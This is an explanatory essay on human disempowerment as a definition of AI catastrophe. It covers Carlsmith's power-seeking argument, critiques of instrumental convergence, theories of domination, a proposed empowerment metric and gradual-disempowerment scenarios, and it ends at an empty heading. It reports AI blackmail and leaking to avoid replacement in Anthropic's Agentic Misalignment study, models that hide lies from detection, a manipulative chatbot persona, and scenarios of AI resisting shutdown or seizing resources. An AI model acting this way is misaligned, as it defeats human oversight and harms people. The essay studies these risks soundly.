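# Human disempowerment as a definition of AI catastrophe

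## How did loss of power, rather than extinction, come to define AI catastrophe?

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means the loss of humanity's ability to command resources and influence outcomes. Many people who worry about advanced AI consider this loss, if permanent, a catastrophe comparable to human extinction, and some of the best-known arguments in the field end in disempowerment and leave open whether anyone dies. Writers disagree about what sort of power humanity would lose, whether AI systems would have to seize it, and whether losing it would be so terrible if people still lived well. The idea has a short history, most of which consists of a general definition of catastrophe and one long report about AI.

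### Catastrophe without extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He defined it as the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, so the term covered more than extinction. He sorted these outcomes into four classes. In "crunches", human life continues in some form but never develops much further. In "shrieks", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. His examples of shrieks include a repressive world government and a flawed superintelligence.

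Toby Ord, also a philosopher, shortened the definition in the 2020 book *The Precipice*: an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Alongside extinction, Ord counted a collapse of civilisation that nobody can reverse and a dystopia that nobody can escape. The thought behind both definitions is that extinction is so bad largely because of the future it rules out. If some other event rules out nearly as much, it belongs in the same category, survivors or not. (How to measure "potential" is a harder matter, and Ord deliberately left it vague.)

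### Carlsmith's six premises

By 2020 several writers had argued that AI could cause such a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to set out their core argument as numbered premises, with a probability for each. He released the report in April 2021 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in June 2022. He adopted Ord's definition almost unchanged, and in a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he described such a catastrophe to students as an event that could "destroy the entire future".

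Carlsmith is concerned with what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which have three properties. The first is advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. The second is agentic planning, meaning that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. The third is strategic awareness, meaning that they can use those models to predict with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

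Each premise is about what will happen by 2070. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
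| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and with high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage in all) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last two rows matter most for the concept. The product after premise 5 is about 5.4%, and premise 6, which Carlsmith puts at 95%, lowers it by only roughly a quarter of a percentage point. His estimate of catastrophe is therefore, for practical purposes, an estimate of disempowerment. But he says he hadn't thought about premise 6 very much, and someone who put it at 50% would get a final estimate of 2.7%.

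Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on these numbers. When he used low-end and high-end figures for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would add a point or two for cases that don't fit the premises exactly, such as systems that seek power without quite being APS systems. He also worried that using many premises makes the total too low, because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities to anything. As a partial check, he regrouped the argument into three premises, assigned them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

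### Why a planning system would want power

In a footnote, Carlsmith loosely defines power as whatever is useful to many different kinds of agents, with many different objectives, in their surroundings. Money, computing power, energy, infrastructure and social influence all qualify. This definition makes it almost a truism that power is useful. If a system's objectives have gone wrong, and its models of the world are good enough to show that more power would further those objectives, it has a reason to seek power, whatever the objectives are. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same few intermediate ones. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources as intermediate goals of this kind.

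In a toy example of instrumental convergence, OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith grants that the environment is very simple and that it isn't clear how much planning was involved. He calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim about what to expect by default, so training could in principle produce exceptions.

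AI can go wrong in many ways, but Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because a system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has. That makes it hard to see how the harm would reach an existential scale before somebody stopped it. He imagines an AI system that runs the electrical grid for two towns and, through a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. People get hurt, and engineers notice the problem and fix it. If the same system hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers, then unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but passive, it would be actively working against them.

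The argument also stops depending on extinction here. Carlsmith lists eleven factors and mechanisms that bear on whether an AI system could gain power over humans, including secrecy, hacking, money, persuasion and control of automated factories. The capacity for mass destruction comes last, and he adds that the main route could be largely peaceful, such as selling goods and services that people want. All of these can lead to the outcome in premise 5, though only some involve killing anyone.

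### Almost all humans, permanently

Premise 5 concerns humans losing power, regardless of who gains it. Earlier discussions often pictured a single AI system dominating the world. Carlsmith thinks the risk is broader, because many systems of similar capability could compete and bargain with one another while humans had no real part in the outcome. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who are disempowered relative to humans even though no one person or institution rules the world. Chimpanzees also still exist, so they are a fair example of disempowerment without extinction.

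The comparison is weak evidence of how likely any of this is, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans can control a good deal about how they build AI.

The word "permanently" narrows the premise further by excluding even a trillion-dollar disaster if people recover from it. Carlsmith also excludes from his estimate cases in which AI puts the wrong humans in charge, and he doesn't object to people one day knowingly choosing to share power with AI systems. An intermediate case, in which humans can't dislodge a power-seeking system but keep some power of their own, is harder to classify. Carlsmith doubts that this would last, since a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to expand.

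### Does useful mean pursued?

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the step from "power is useful" to "AI systems will take it". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims that people tend to conflate. Goal Realization holds that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit holds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Hardly anyone disputes Goal Realization, but the argument for AI catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't necessarily rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares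 about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

People usually try to close the gap by saying that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning they will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that this is far too weak, since a system that placed slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea would be misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care much too little about disempowering people, or value something else so strongly that it outweighed that concern. Thorstad thinks the evidence for misalignment on this scale is thin. Much of it comes from very simple systems, like an agent that learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours in order to test cancer drugs as fast as possible. Thorstad put this scenario to GPT-4o, an OpenAI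 language model that was by then no longer among the best, and it refused on moral grounds. Thorstad also argues that the mathematical theorems meant to prove that AI systems will seek power don't establish the third claim.

Carlsmith had answered part of this in 2021, when he wrote that the main difficulty is getting AI systems to pursue what people want for its own sake, not getting them to understand it. GPT-4o's refusal is good evidence that it understands what people want, but weaker evidence that it pursues this for its own sake, since a system that had learned to say the right thing would refuse too. Thorstad accepts that a system intent on disempowering humanity would be unlikely to say so.

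Carlsmith points out that people show restraint while living mostly among others of similar ability, under laws, and with little to gain from a grab for power. Few devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. For a sufficiently capable AI system, a great deal of power might be as easy to get as the cheque. This doesn't fully answer Thorstad's bank example, which assumes no risk of getting caught and so leaves only conscience to restrain people. The main question seems to be whether training will give AI systems scruples as reliable as a decent person's in situations nobody tested.

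I think Thorstad is right that nobody has established the strong claim.

 

But Carlsmith never claimed certainty. The probabilities he gives premises 3, 4 and 5 multiply to about 10%, and he lists instrumental convergence among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. A reader can agree that the strong claim lacks a proof and still think 10% is about right. His fifth premise also concerns power-seeking in aggregate, so no single system has to try to take over the world. A reader whom Thorstad persuades should assign lower probabilities to premises 3 to 5, but has no new reason to change the probability of premise 6.

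### From 5% to double digits

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that raised his overall estimate to above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises. A shorter version of the report appeared in 2025 as a chapter of the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. Carlsmith had previewed the chapter in March 2023, quoting its conclusion, which compares advanced AI to "a second advanced species". Thorstad reproduces the chapter's premises, and the last two still lead from the full disempowerment of humanity to existential catastrophe.

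Carlsmith's most recent figure comes from November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to join the AI company Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. This figure has no 2070 deadline and no premises attached, so it doesn't show that his estimate has risen further since 2022. He wrote of "extinction or full-scale disempowerment" in that essay, and of humans being "killed or disempowered" in a later one, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

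By late 2026, premises 1 and 2 have largely come true. AI systems prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and companies compete to sell agents that plan and act on their own. Setting those two premises to 100% and keeping the other four figures from 2021 gives a product of 9.9%.

Researchers have also found evidence of what Carlsmith calls warning shots, or misaligned power-seeking in systems still weak enough for people to correct. For *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic placed 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies, where they could read and send email. When they faced replacement, or when the company's plans conflicted with the goal they had been given, models from every developer at least sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential documents. Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave the models few other options,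 and the people in them were fictional. In Thorstad's terms this looks like Goal Pursuit, since some of the models acted to keep themselves running and self-preservation is on Bostrom's list, but it falls far short of an attempt to disempower humanity.

Carlsmith gives three reasons why warnings might not be enough. First, noticing a problem doesn't solve it. For example, a developer who penalises a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. Second, more capable systems may give fewer warnings, because they can better predict what they would get caught doing. Third, some developers will continue even when everyone knows the risk. He compares this to climate change, where the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896.

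### Extinction or disempowerment

Other organisations now use disempowerment in much the same way. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025), a profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, breaks the case into five claims. The third, that power-seeking AI systems could disempower humanity "and cause an existential catastrophe", combines Carlsmith's fifth and sixth premises.

The change also appears in the surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group, has run since 2016. In the first, the group asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced machine intelligence would be extremely bad, and gave human extinction as the example. In 2022 it added a question about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and it was 10% for a version that specified human inability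 to control advanced AI as the cause.

Katja Grace and colleagues repeated both questions in a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The medians were again 5% and 10%, and the means were about 16% and 19%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome.

These numbers cover both extinction and disempowerment, though people often quote them as estimates of extinction risk alone. A researcher who answers 10% might be thinking almost entirely of one or the other, and readers can't tell which from the answer. Because the question says "similarly", respondents may also count only a loss of power that is as permanent and severe as extinction. The survey makes that comparison part of the question, whereas Carlsmith had made it a separate premise with a probability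 that readers could dispute.

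## What kind of power would humanity lose?

Anyone who answered that survey had to decide what "disempowerment" meant, and so does anyone who reads Carlsmith's fifth premise. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) draws on decades of debate among political theorists about the nature of power. He examines whether humans would necessarily lose their power if AI systems gained a great deal of it, which writers on AI had mostly taken for granted.

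### Power over people and power to do things

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl gave a well-known account of power-over. Roughly, one person has power over another to the extent that they can get that person to do things he or she wouldn't otherwise do. Hanna Pitkin and Peter Morriss wrote about power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. The two often go together, but a hermit with good tools and plenty of food has a lot of power-to without having power over anyone.

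Having somebody else in charge doesn't always disempower people. In an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent, and the coach uses this authority to build their skills and careers. Bales therefore reserves "domination" for illegitimate power-over. He doesn't settle what makes power-over illegitimate, though one plausible sign is that its holder can ignore the interests of the people under it.

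AI could also disempower people without dominating them. Bales calls it incapacitation when people lose the power-to they need to build a flourishing life, such as the ability to get food and shelter, make friends and find meaning in what they do. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. It concerns the species as a whole, so a human dictator ruling with AI wouldn't count, even though nearly everyone would have lost their influence.

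### The master who never interferes

In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) restates the view he has defended since the 1990s, that someone can dominate others without using their power over them. His model is the Roman slave, who was unfree however much latitude the master allowed. In Pettit's sense, someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it, and dominates the choice if they can do any of this more or less at will. Suppose an employer could fire staff for speaking out at election time but lets them speak. Pettit denies that the staff are free, because they can speak only with the employer's permission.

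The philosopher Robert Sparrow has turned this view against "friendly" AI, meaning a superintelligent system that wishes humans well. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that, with luck, such machines might keep us as pets, but for Sparrow even a kind owner is still an owner. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) sets out the reasoning in steps. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in our choices whenever it liked, so it would dominate us even if it never interfered. We should therefore not want it to exist. Consulting people first wouldn't help. Governments consult people too, but citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

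A common complaint about Pettit's theory is that it implies domination is everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the examples of a gentle giant who could overpower weaker people and a devoted carer who could throw a patient down the stairs. One reply is to count only what people can do without risking punishment, and police and courts could punish the giant. A superintelligence could, by assumption, evade any punishment humans devised, so Sparrow's case withstands this reply better than the giant example does.

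Luck accepts that there is domination but denies that it has to be bad. If domination were always bad, we would have grounds to hope that God doesn't exist. And if a decadent future humanity set out to destroy every alien civilisation, a friendly AI that could overrule it would be better than one that couldn't. Niko Kolodny disagrees more deeply. In his rival theory, which Pettit discusses, the main complaint is about inferiority, or standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. On this account only natural persons can stand in that relation, so humans could not, strictly speaking, be an AI system's inferiors, however powerful it was.

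Bales thinks domination in Pettit's sense would follow fairly directly if AIs became capable and numerous enough and ran the main military and economic systems. He focuses on the less obvious question of whether the AIs would actually exercise illegitimate power over people.

### A word that changes meaning

A quick argument for human disempowerment is that AI systems will gain power, and whenever one party gains power, another loses it, so others, presumably including humans, will lose power.

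Bales finds that this argument equivocates between two meanings of "power". The first claim, that power always comes at somebody's expense, is true of domination, because nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. It is false of power-to, since a researcher who cures cancer and gets rich gains power-to, and so do the patients who recover. But the power that people expect AI systems to seek is power-to. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what helps an agent reach its goals, and Carlsmith defines power in the same sense. Even if domination always comes at somebody's expense and AI systems will gain power-to, it doesn't follow that humans will lose out.

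Humans might still lose out, but the argument needs another step. Bales considers two candidates for that step, assuming for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain power and that their goals won't include respect for human flourishing.

### Controlling people

An AI system that wants power-to might also want power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Both motives apply only if the system's abilities fall within a middle range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system couldn't control people, and a very strong one would have little reason to, because it could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from them.

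If capabilities improve gradually, some systems should pass through a stage where they can control humanity but still need it. That stage may not exist, though, since any system able to take control might already be too strong to need people. A system might also control people only during this stage and then leave them alone. That would be dreadful to live through, but it wouldn't satisfy Carlsmith's fifth premise, which requires permanent disempowerment.

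Force would also have to work better than trade. Countries often buy what others produce instead of seizing it, because war is expensive and even the stronger side can lose. People would probably retaliate against an AI system that attacked them, perhaps with help from AI systems they still controlled. If several systems were rivals, people might ally with some against others. But Bales also cites research suggesting that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while having many trading partners can make war more likely because each country depends less on any one partner. So a world of many AI systems might offer humans more allies but give each system less reason to keep the peace with humans. Trade is not always harmless either. Critics of international lending accuse rich countries of using loans to control poorer ones.

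Even a system that controlled people might not ruin their lives or take over civilisation. That depends largely on whether its goals are broadly scoped, meaning that they cover long periods and large scales. For example, a trading system has a narrow goal if it has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute, and a broad one if it has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. With the broad goal, it could always use more human labour, and even minor human interference would reduce its profits. Broad goals therefore make both incapacitation and disenfranchisement more likely.

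### Taking what people need

The other repaired argument doesn't require AI systems to control anyone. Gaining power-to changes the world, sometimes in ways that leave less for others. A company that buys up the last good metal deposits leaves less for everyone else, though one that invents a better mining method may leave everybody with more. If AI systems had broadly scoped goals and could take nearly all the world's resources, they might leave people without enough to live on. In the extreme version, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI has no feelings about humans but could use the atoms in their bodies.

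This argument doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, because a system could want the resources even if humans were no threat and no use to it. It depends heavily on broadly scoped goals, though Bales notes an exception in which a great many systems with modest needs together use up the world's resources, like locusts. It also seems the stronger of the two arguments, because it assumes less about how AI systems and humans would interact. But it has the same gap that Thorstad found, since a system could want resources without wanting them without limit. Bales considers the existing case for broadly scoped goals speculative, and guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably. He also grants that if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about the goals and capabilities of future AI, their case for disempowerment is fairly strong.

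### Earth for humans, the galaxy for AI

Bales imagines a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it.

People on Earth in this story can build good lives, so nobody is incapacitated, but humanity is disenfranchised because it has no say in nearly all of what civilisation becomes. This is an odd kind of loss, since humans have no say over the rest of the galaxy today either. Bales counts it as a loss because he compares humanity's influence with what it would otherwise have had. Someone who compares it with humanity's influence today could say that humanity has lost nothing, and Bales leaves it somewhat open whether the word "disempowerment" fits.

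Whether the AI systems dominate humans depends on why they leave Earth alone. In one version, they care a little about human flourishing and autonomy. They could take Earth but choose not to, so by Pettit's standard they dominate everyone on it, as the indulgent employer dominates the staff. In another, humans have weapons that could do enough damage, even after a first strike by the AI systems, to deter them from attacking. Humans then have a check of their own, and the case looks more like that of two evenly matched gunslingers who could each kill the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute about whether such "mutual domination" is domination at all.

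People's daily lives could be identical whether AI systems spared them out of kindness or they had a working deterrent. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and power, the ability to get it against resistance. Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, which makes Mexico luckier but not more powerful. Humans spared out of kindness would be lucky in this sense, while humans with a deterrent would have some power.

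Counting the example as disempowerment should make premise 5 of Carlsmith's argument easier to accept, because more outcomes would satisfy it. But premise 6, that the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, then has to hold for a future in which people live well.

### Wanting what suits the powerful

The social theorist Steven Lukes argued that one way to exercise power over people is to shape what they want, so that they never resist. Lukes and Haglund take an example from Thomas Frank's account of Kansas politics. Republicans often presented repealing the estate tax as help for struggling small farmers, but the very rich benefited by far the most, and farms made up only a tiny share of the assets taxed each year. Farmers who supported repeal for that reason were acting freely in one sense, but they were also serving someone else's interests.

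An AI system could influence civilisation in the same way, by changing the beliefs and preferences of the humans who make the decisions. Bales says in a note that this isn't disenfranchisement, though it raises similar issues. People might not suffer incapacitation either, and might sincerely report that their lives were going well. Domination covers part of the problem, since Pettit counts manipulating how people see their options as interference. But he has in mind an agent who knows it has this power, and Lukes and Haglund insist that the powerful often shape beliefs without any strategic purpose. A chatbot that millions of people consult might also shape beliefs without such a purpose, and researchers have already looked for signs of this influence in real conversations.

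It is hard to tell when this has happened, because someone has to judge what people's real interests are. A farmer might reply that he understood the tax and opposed it on principle. Lukes and Haglund accept that every account of power involves such judgements.

### Control without involvement

The political theorist Patchen Markell argued in the journal *Political Theory* in 2008 that non-domination covers only one of two concerns about human agency. It covers control, or who can impose their will on whom, but not involvement, or how far people take part in what happens. Markell called the loss of involvement usurpation. The political theorist Cordelli uses both ideas in a critique of capitalism, arguing that it deprives people of collective control over the creation of the future and of involvement in it.

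This example extends Markell's argument to AI, which he was not writing about. Suppose AI systems asked everyone what they wanted, carried it out faithfully and could not override a human veto. They would dominate nobody. People would have what they need to live well, and humanity would keep the final say over civilisation, so none of the three forms would clearly apply. But suppose the AI systems also did all the research, drafted all the laws and wrote most of the music, while people mainly approved things. On Markell's view there would be something to object to, but it is less clear whether this would be a loss of power. Someone who hires an architect hasn't lost any power worth worrying about, but it might be different if no human could design a building any more.

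### Measuring power in bits

An AI system can't protect human power unless somebody specifies how to measure it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula and suggest making the result the system's main objective. They start from a list of all the goals a person might have, without asking which ones the person actually has. For each goal they work out C, the probability that the person would attain it, marked down for delay. C depends on how the person would act if they had that goal, on what other people would do, and on what the AI system itself would do. With the setting the authors favour, the person's power is then

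power = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

Ignoring delay, someone who can choose between two outcomes and be certain of getting the chosen one has log₂ 2, or 1 bit of power. With eight such outcomes, they would have 3 bits. Someone who instead chooses between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own, can aim for any of four outcomes but has only a one-half chance of getting it. Squaring these four chances and adding them gives 4 × ¼ = 1, and log₂ 1 is 0 bits. Without the squaring, this person would have 1 bit, the same as someone choosing between two certain outcomes. Heitzig and Potham think reliable choices should count for more, so they require an exponent greater than 1 and argue that 2 is a natural value.

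They combine individuals in a way that strongly favours the weakest:

total = −log₂ (sum over all people of 2^(−ξ × power))

The parameter ξ sets how much inequality matters. If ξ is 1, two people with 5 bits each have a total of 4, while one person with 10 bits and another with none have a total just below 0. If ξ is 3, taking a person's last bit is never worth it, even if doing so gives unlimited power to seven others who started with 1 bit each. Further formulas extend the measure over time and uncertainty. So far this is theory, with results for small made-up situations. Estimating these quantities in large situations is left to later work.

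The measure fits incapacitation better than it fits the other two forms, because it measures power-to. The fit is still inexact, because the formula treats every goal alike. In principle, a person could lose the ability to see friends and still get a higher score by gaining enough trivial options.

C mostly misses domination in Pettit's sense. It reflects what the AI system will do, so people's score doesn't fall if the system could overrule everyone but never will. In one of the paper's examples, the system can disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. It usually keeps the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people would have less power if they permanently lost its help. Yet Sparrow thinks people need to be able to get rid of the system in order to be free. Heitzig and Potham suggest partly remedying this by making the system assume a small chance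 that it will one day start acting at random or even minimising human power. People's dependence on the system would then lower their score.

The formula also doesn't address the worries that come from Lukes and Markell. Since it ignores people's actual goals, a system could change what they want without affecting the result. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the system might even give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to coordinate. The formula also counts a goal that the AI system achieves for someone as much as one the person achieves alone, so it doesn't measure people's involvement.

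The formula doesn't help much with disenfranchisement. It has no term for the AI system's own power, and the paper treats it as debatable whether a system that gains more power than humans is a problem if humans gain too. The formula also adds up the power of individuals, and hardly anyone has a measurable influence on civilisation to begin with. A note in the paper mentions an alternative that would measure what groups of people can achieve together. If the group were all of humanity, this version could register the loss in Bales's galaxy example, provided somebody had included the future of the galaxy in the list of goals.

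## Can humanity lose power without any AI seizing it?

Carlsmith and Bales both ask what would happen if AI systems sought power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose power even if no AI system sought it. Every AI system might do roughly what its operators asked. Companies, governments and ordinary people would each gradually hand over more work and decisions to AI because they benefited from doing so, until humans had no real influence left.

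### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution or AI system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think the main institutions are fairly well aligned at present because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human labour and thought, so they can't keep running if they neglect people too badly. This second, implicit source of alignment probably matters more than explicit control, but it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

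In their example, someone in a rich city can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all work for money, and the customer has money mainly from doing useful work too. Nobody in this chain has to care about the customer. But if machines did all the work better and more cheaply, most customers would lose their wages, and businesses would have less reason to supply them with coffee or anything else.

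Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do. AI could take over both. Explicit control would then weaken too, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer who doesn't need the workers, and companies lose little from a boycott by people with little to spend.

People could refuse to hand over the work, but refusing would put them at a disadvantage. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computers it runs on, whereas a human expert takes years to train, so a firm that insists on human approval for every decision will probably lose business to one that doesn't. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes how this might happen. The first firms and politicians to rely on AI do well, so their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its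 AI system, and the share price falls sharply because the system had the better strategy. Officials find that they don't understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. Kulveit and colleagues add that people will stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more likely to take over the work that needs those skills.

AI could also worsen faults that institutions already have. A media company can earn more from programmes that its audience can't stop watching, and AI would make the company better at producing them.

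This argument doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, so Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking don't undermine it. But it makes the demanding assumptions that AI will become a better substitute for people in almost every role and that competition will be too strong for law or custom to restrain.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

The state is the best case to examine in detail because historians and political scientists have long studied why governments came to answer to the people they ruled. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that rulers depended on their subjects for taxes, labour and military service, and that this dependence pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. A ruler who needed money and recruits for a war had to bargain for them. Similarly, a state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools. Kulveit and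 colleagues think this helps explain how South Korea and Taiwan, whose authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, became democracies within about two generations.

A government can depend on its citizens without wishing them well. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan traces public school systems partly to governments that wanted obedient citizens after violent conflict. But even governments with bad motives needed people who could work and fight.

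Most governments rely heavily on taxing their citizens. If AI systems did most of the work, much of the revenue would come from the companies that ran them, and a government could neglect its people's education without losing much money. Rentier states, which live largely on oil revenue or other income from abroad, are a precedent. People who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

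The precedent of oil states could overstate or understate the risk from AI. Norway discovered its first big oil field in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy, and it has remained one, so oil money doesn't by itself undo institutions that people already have. But even the richest oil states have needed people as soldiers, police and clerks, and a state run by AI might not.

Soldiers and police restrain a government because they come from the population it rules. If it treats that population badly enough, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and any of them can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Even a totalitarian regime needs people to staff its secret police. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove this need, so people would lose revolution as a last resort. Surveillance might also let a government break up protests before they got going.

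Officials restrain a government in quieter ways. Laws never cover every case, so the people who apply them use judgement, and a court or a parliament can question those people afterwards. AI systems could apply the rules faster and more consistently, and they wouldn't take bribes or build up a following. Some of these advantages are also reasons an autocrat might prefer AI. Elections could continue, but a vote might change very little if politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law meant, and other AI systems then carried the laws out.

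A government might go ahead despite its misgivings because it fears a rival that has none. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and others, who wrote in 2024 that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

### The economy and culture

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so companies mostly produce what people want. If wages disappeared and no other income replaced them, companies would increasingly produce for one another, and might build computing infrastructure on land that people wanted for houses.

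Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now these have needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep such an ideology going without any followers. A small early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so it is only modest evidence that AI can affect which ideas last.

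### Twice the income, a twentieth of the economy

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

People could become richer and less powerful at the same time. Suppose humans receive all of the world's income, 100 units a year. Some decades later, their income has doubled to 200 units and prices haven't changed, but the economy has grown fortyfold, to 4,000 units, so their share has fallen to 5%. AI-run businesses that no human really controls receive the rest. If the government taxes all income at the same rate, people now supply only 5% of its revenue, so it could manage without their taxes fairly easily.

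This is relative disempowerment, but it could become absolute. Suppose the AI-run businesses also want land and energy, and bid up the price of necessities fivefold. The 200 units would then buy only 40% as much food and heating as people could afford at the start. Entertainment might still be almost free, because computers could produce it cheaply.

The example assumes that humans don't control the other 95%. At present AI systems can't legally own anything, and companies ultimately belong to people or their governments. If that continued and the owners stayed in control, wages could fall to nothing while the human share stayed at 100%, though perhaps in very few hands. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners would stay in control, because AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. They also cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy,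 which had a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This comparison only partly supports their argument, because the aristocrats lost power to other humans.

### Why the state might not rescue the economy

A healthy institution can correct a failing one, as when a state regulates a harmful industry, but the failing institution can also influence the healthy one. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway both governments and public attitudes.

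Kulveit and colleagues accept that taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income could keep people well off after wages are lost, but they think it could weaken people's political position. The state now depends on people for taxes, whereas under this arrangement people would depend on the state for their income. The government could threaten to stop that income, a power it lacks today, and it would also have less need of the people it supported. Something similar could happen in culture, where a state strong enough to block manipulative AI content could also decide what people get to hear.

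How serious this is depends partly on how the payments work. Pensioners in democracies rely on the state but still have some power because they vote in large numbers, although they also live among workers and soldiers whom the state still needs. Giving everyone a share in the AI companies might give governments less control over people than a monthly payment would, but people would still need the state to enforce their ownership.

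### Would people put up with it?

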